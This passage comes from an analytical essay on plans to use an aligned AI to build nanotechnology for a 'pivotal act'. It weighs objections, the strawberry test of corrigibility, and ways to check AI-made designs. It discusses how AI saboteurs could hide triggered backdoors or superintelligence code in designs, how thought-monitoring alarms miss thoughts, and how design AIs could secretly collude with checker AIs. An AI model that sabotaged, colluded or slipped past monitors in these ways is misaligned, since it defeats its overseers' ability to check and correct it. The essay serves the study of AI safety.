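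Another participant pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs, and that chip designers could learn which features the nanomachines looked for and disguise their chips. Yudkowsky accepted that further moves might be necessary but thought the team could make them. In that case, the operators would need nanomachines that keep working even as people try to fool them, which is harder than destroying a fixed list of targets once.

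One critic of Yudkowsky's warning expects nanotechnology to develop in steps and spread through society, so that people would have defences by the time the most dangerous machines were possible. If so, a hostile AI would be less likely to take everyone by surprise. But the first group with an aligned AI would also lose its lead, because its rivals would have similar machines and the same defences.

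### The circularity objection

The second condition may already contain the whole problem. The objection runs as follows:

1. People want nanotechnology because nobody knows how to align a very capable AI, and they need more time to find out.
2. To develop nanotechnology soon enough, they need a very capable AI.
3. If that AI is not aligned, it can turn its abilities, and perhaps the nanotechnology, against them.
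4. Therefore they have to solve the alignment problem before they can carry out the plan that was meant to give them time to solve it.

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* briefly argues that an AI able to carry out a pivotal act would itself be very difficult to make safe. Yudkowsky agrees that such an AI would be dangerous. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of the kinds of AI that people would have to align correctly on the first attempt begins with one they have authorised to build nanotechnology.

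The plan is not circular if aligning an AI for one limited job is much easier than aligning it for everything. The page *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, suggests that finding a safe way to do one valuable task might be simpler than identifying all of human value. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, recommends aiming the first such AIs at "simple limited goals" that end the immediate danger. Yudkowsky also sets a low standard for success, since he would accept an AI that did the job with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

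Yudkowsky hopes that designing molecular machines is a limited job of this kind. He told Ngo that it was "lethally dangerous, but still less dangerous" than asking an AI to solve alignment, which would require the AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that barely models human minds but understands the material world well enough that it might invent nanotechnology.

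Discussing a proposal by Drexler to use several AIs that check one another, Yudkowsky said he preferred a single AI that thinks only about nanotechnology and one use for it, and never about its programmers, other minds or the design of AI. An alarm would go off if it started to think about those topics, and the operators would then have to abandon the project. If they instead stopped that train of thought and carried on, the alarm would eventually miss another one. An alarm that caught 95 percent of such thoughts would, on average, first miss one at the twentieth. He guessed that this approach would be "much safer - albeit still doomed" compared with having AIs spy on one another.

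A participant in the discussion asked Yudkowsky how he knew that this kind of nanotechnology was physically possible. The participant added that a pivotal act might need technologies that "can't be designed without thinking about minds", and asked, "How do we know otherwise?" Yudkowsky replied that advance design work and the example of biology give high confidence that such machines are possible. His reply answers the first question but doesn't address whether the technologies needed for a pivotal act can be designed without thinking about minds.

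Part of his hope is reasonable, because calculating whether a carbon atom will stay on a surface involves no people, and today's protein-design programs do useful work without any model of human behaviour. The difficulty is in using the machines. To destroy GPUs without harming anyone, they would have to recognise computers, avoid people and vital equipment, and cope with owners who hide their chips. A planner could leave those decisions to humans or choose a task that needs fewer such decisions, but either choice would limit what the machines could do.

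Yudkowsky's own views about AI give another reason for doubt. He argues that nobody can build a system that is good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones, because the two skills have too much in common. Soares expects that an AI that masters physics and bioengineering will also master psychology. If they are right, an AI trained only to design nanosystems might learn to reason about people even if the task didn't require it. Ngo was less sure of this. He found it plausible that people could build an AI that understood science much better than they do but was much less inclined to pursue goals in the world.

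Using less capable AI could weaken the objection. A participant in another discussion thought that people could develop nanotechnology with a fairly narrow and unintelligent AI. Somebody replied that designs for tiny machines already exist and that the difficulty is assembling them. This is largely right, although better design tools could help find parts that are easier to assemble. People would not have to trust a narrow tool as they would a superhuman AI, but they would have to run the research programme themselves, which would probably take longer and give rivals more time to catch up.

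### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky has long used a simpler task to explain what a planner needs from an AI. The AI must make two strawberries that are identical down to the cells, though not the molecules, put them on a plate, and then do nothing else. Soares explains that copying the cells requires a very capable AI. If it makes strawberries instead of something else, people have managed to direct it. If it then stops, it is probably corrigible, meaning it accepts limits and correction from its operators.

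The strawberry example is a better model for a nanotechnology plan than burning GPUs because the AI could do the work in a closed room with materials that people supply. A defender of the example said that it resembled the most promising pivotal acts in difficulty and kind. Critics called it unnatural. One argued that an AI that truly cared about people would fail the test, since it would not stand by while 1.8 people died every second. Another expected most of the work to consist of many moderately hard problems specific to one strawberry plant, with few general lessons.

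The first criticism shows that an AI can have good values without being willing to stop, and a planner who asks for one limited job needs it to stop. The other criticism also applies to a nanofactory, where chemists might have to solve a separate problem for each tool and reaction. But the strawberry task leaves out two of the plan's difficulties, because no rival sets a deadline and people can compare the copy with what they already know about strawberries.

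### Testing a machine nobody understands

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people cannot make up for a lack of trust in an AI by checking its work. If they could foresee everything a design would do, the AI would, in his view, be too weak in that field to give them what they needed. He concludes that no result is both "humanly checkable" and powerful enough to save the world. He compares a superhuman design to an air conditioner in the thirteenth century, when a reader could see the correct plans and still not understand why the air came out cold.

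But the reader could switch on the air conditioner and feel the air. People can often test what a machine does without knowing how it works, and checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Yudkowsky conceded to Ngo that, in the extreme case where a computer-checkable proof of one hard theorem would save the world, people might be able to get that proof from an AI that had learned only fairly shallow patterns.

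An AI could provide some of its work on molecular machines in a similarly checkable form. For instance, it could prove that a factory's control program never sends two arms to the same place at once. A simple program could check the proof, however clever the AI that wrote it. But the proof would cover only the property that somebody had thought to specify, and it would apply to the real factory only if the arms behaved as they do in the model.

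Reading the whole design would be impractical. An inspector who read 2,000 characters a minute without stopping would need about 95 years to finish the 100 gigabytes of instructions for Phoenix's tabletop factory. Yudkowsky warns that an AI could hide the code for a new superintelligence in a nanosystem design.

That leaves physical tests, which catch honest mistakes much better than sabotage. Suppose engineers make 1,000 sample machines and none fails. They can then be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent, but if the plan calls for a trillion machines, that still allows up to three billion failures. A saboteur could do much more damage with machines that misbehave only after receiving a secret signal. If the signal were 64 bits long, testers trying a billion signals a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

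Containment limits the damage from mistakes and sabotage. Engineers could run the first machines in a sealed chamber, let only measurements out, and destroy the chamber's contents afterwards. This works well for a factory that stays in the chamber. It is less useful for machines that must work outdoors, because no chamber contains every kind of soil, weather and living thing they will meet. Yudkowsky similarly says that an AI's outputs pass through a world people do not fully understand before they have their effects. He adds that the AI may influence the people who read its reports, which a sealed chamber cannot prevent.

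Engineers could also require the machines to depend on an ingredient that does not exist in nature, so that the machines stop when people stop supplying it. They could test this by withholding the ingredient, but the test would reveal a usable substitute only if that substitute was in the chamber. They would therefore have to try seawater, soil, plastics and many other materials, and they could still miss a combination. For an enclosed factory, a locked store of purified chemicals gives much of the same protection with less reliance on what the AI says about its design.

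Staged trials would expose rarer faults because each stage would use more machines, and people would stop if anything went wrong. Going from 1,000 machines to a trillion takes nine tenfold steps. If the engineers watched each stage for a month before starting the next, the trials would take nine months, longer than the seven months left after an optimistic development schedule. They could skip stages, but they would then rely more on trust. The trials would also miss any machine designed to misbehave only at the last stage.

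How much testing people need therefore depends on how much they already trust the AI. If they have good reason to think it is honest, they mainly have to catch mistakes, and samples, containment and staged trials could do much of that. Tests alone are unlikely to give them good reason to think the AI is honest if they don't already have it.

People might instead ask other AIs to check the designs. Yudkowsky expects this to fail once the AIs are capable enough to reason about one another's code. An AI that designs nanosystems could secretly commit to sharing the universe with any checker that let its design through. Drexler objects that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem", not a general appeal to the AIs' intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that people might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but asks what such AIs could do to prevent a disaster.

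Drexler argues that superhuman AIs could be excellent at limited engineering and planning tasks, and could help people build strong physical defences before a hostile AI exists. Nobody has tested either prediction on such AIs. But his proposal has a practical advantage over a plan to burn the world's GPUs, because partly effective defences may still help, whereas burning half of the GPUs would leave rivals with the other half.

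### From example to stand-in

Yudkowsky told Ngo that burning GPUs was "not the most alignable act" because the nanomachines would have to operate in the open world, and that "we should do some other thing instead". On another occasion he called it "an unrealistic pivotal act".

He has been less clear about whether nanotechnology is only an example. In the discussion with Drexler, he still described building "nanotech good enough to flip the tables" as the job for his narrow AI. The nanotechnology would be used for a simpler task than destroying GPUs, but he chose not to say what that task was. Without knowing it, nobody else can judge how many machines the task would take, whether they would have to leave a sealed building, or whether some easier technology would do.

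Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about AI takeover no longer depends on nanotechnology. They guess that a superintelligence could develop it, but they write in the supplement to their 2025 book, "This guess isn't critical to the argument we make in the book." They deliberately chose a takeover story that "doesn't assume the AI has anything like a general-purpose ability" to manufacture with atomic precision. They think humanity would lose even to an AI without that ability, though they add that the AI "probably will have an utterly overwhelming technological advantage".

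In another supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story's last chapter does include nanotechnology, such as artificial ribosomes and "tiny molecular machines". They call these technologies speculative, but describe the ending as "our actual best guess according to what's physically possible". They wrote it partly to show how much is at stake, and they say it doesn't matter how close a superintelligence could come to the limits of what's possible.

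Critics had been asking for this separation for years. In the 2013 essay *For FAI*, whose title uses an older name for aligned AI, a critic who had worked in materials science argued that bringing in nanotechnology "harms the credibility of AI researchers". A story in which an AI takes over with nanotechnology is less probable than one in which it takes over by any means, even if the detail makes the story more convincing. The critic thought an AI could take control by manipulating people and rigging elections, and worried that physicists would stop listening once nanobots were mentioned.

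The critic's physics was weaker than the point about credibility. The essay compares molecular nanotechnology to building a chosen Lego structure by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded, which fairly describes much ordinary chemistry but not CBN's later experiments. The point about credibility doesn't depend on this comparison. A participant in the discussion with Drexler reported seeing several sceptics on social media for whom Yudkowsky's "crazy leaps of faith about nanotech" were a key reason to reject the whole argument about AI risk.

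Some people who share Yudkowsky's concern now prefer examples involving pandemics or ordinary robots. One of them tried such a story on fewer than ten people, and it seemed more convincing to them and less like science fiction. Yudkowsky objects that a pandemic alone would not give an AI the factories and power stations it needs to survive without people. He also fears that listeners would start planning how to beat the pandemic instead of seeing it as the minimum an AI could do. Both objections have some merit, but neither is a reason to make nanotechnology the central example, and his book shows that he can make the argument without it.

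Someone who wants to use an aligned AI to end the danger without nanotechnology would have to name another tool, show that it was strong enough, and ask the same five questions about design, trust, access, checking and time.
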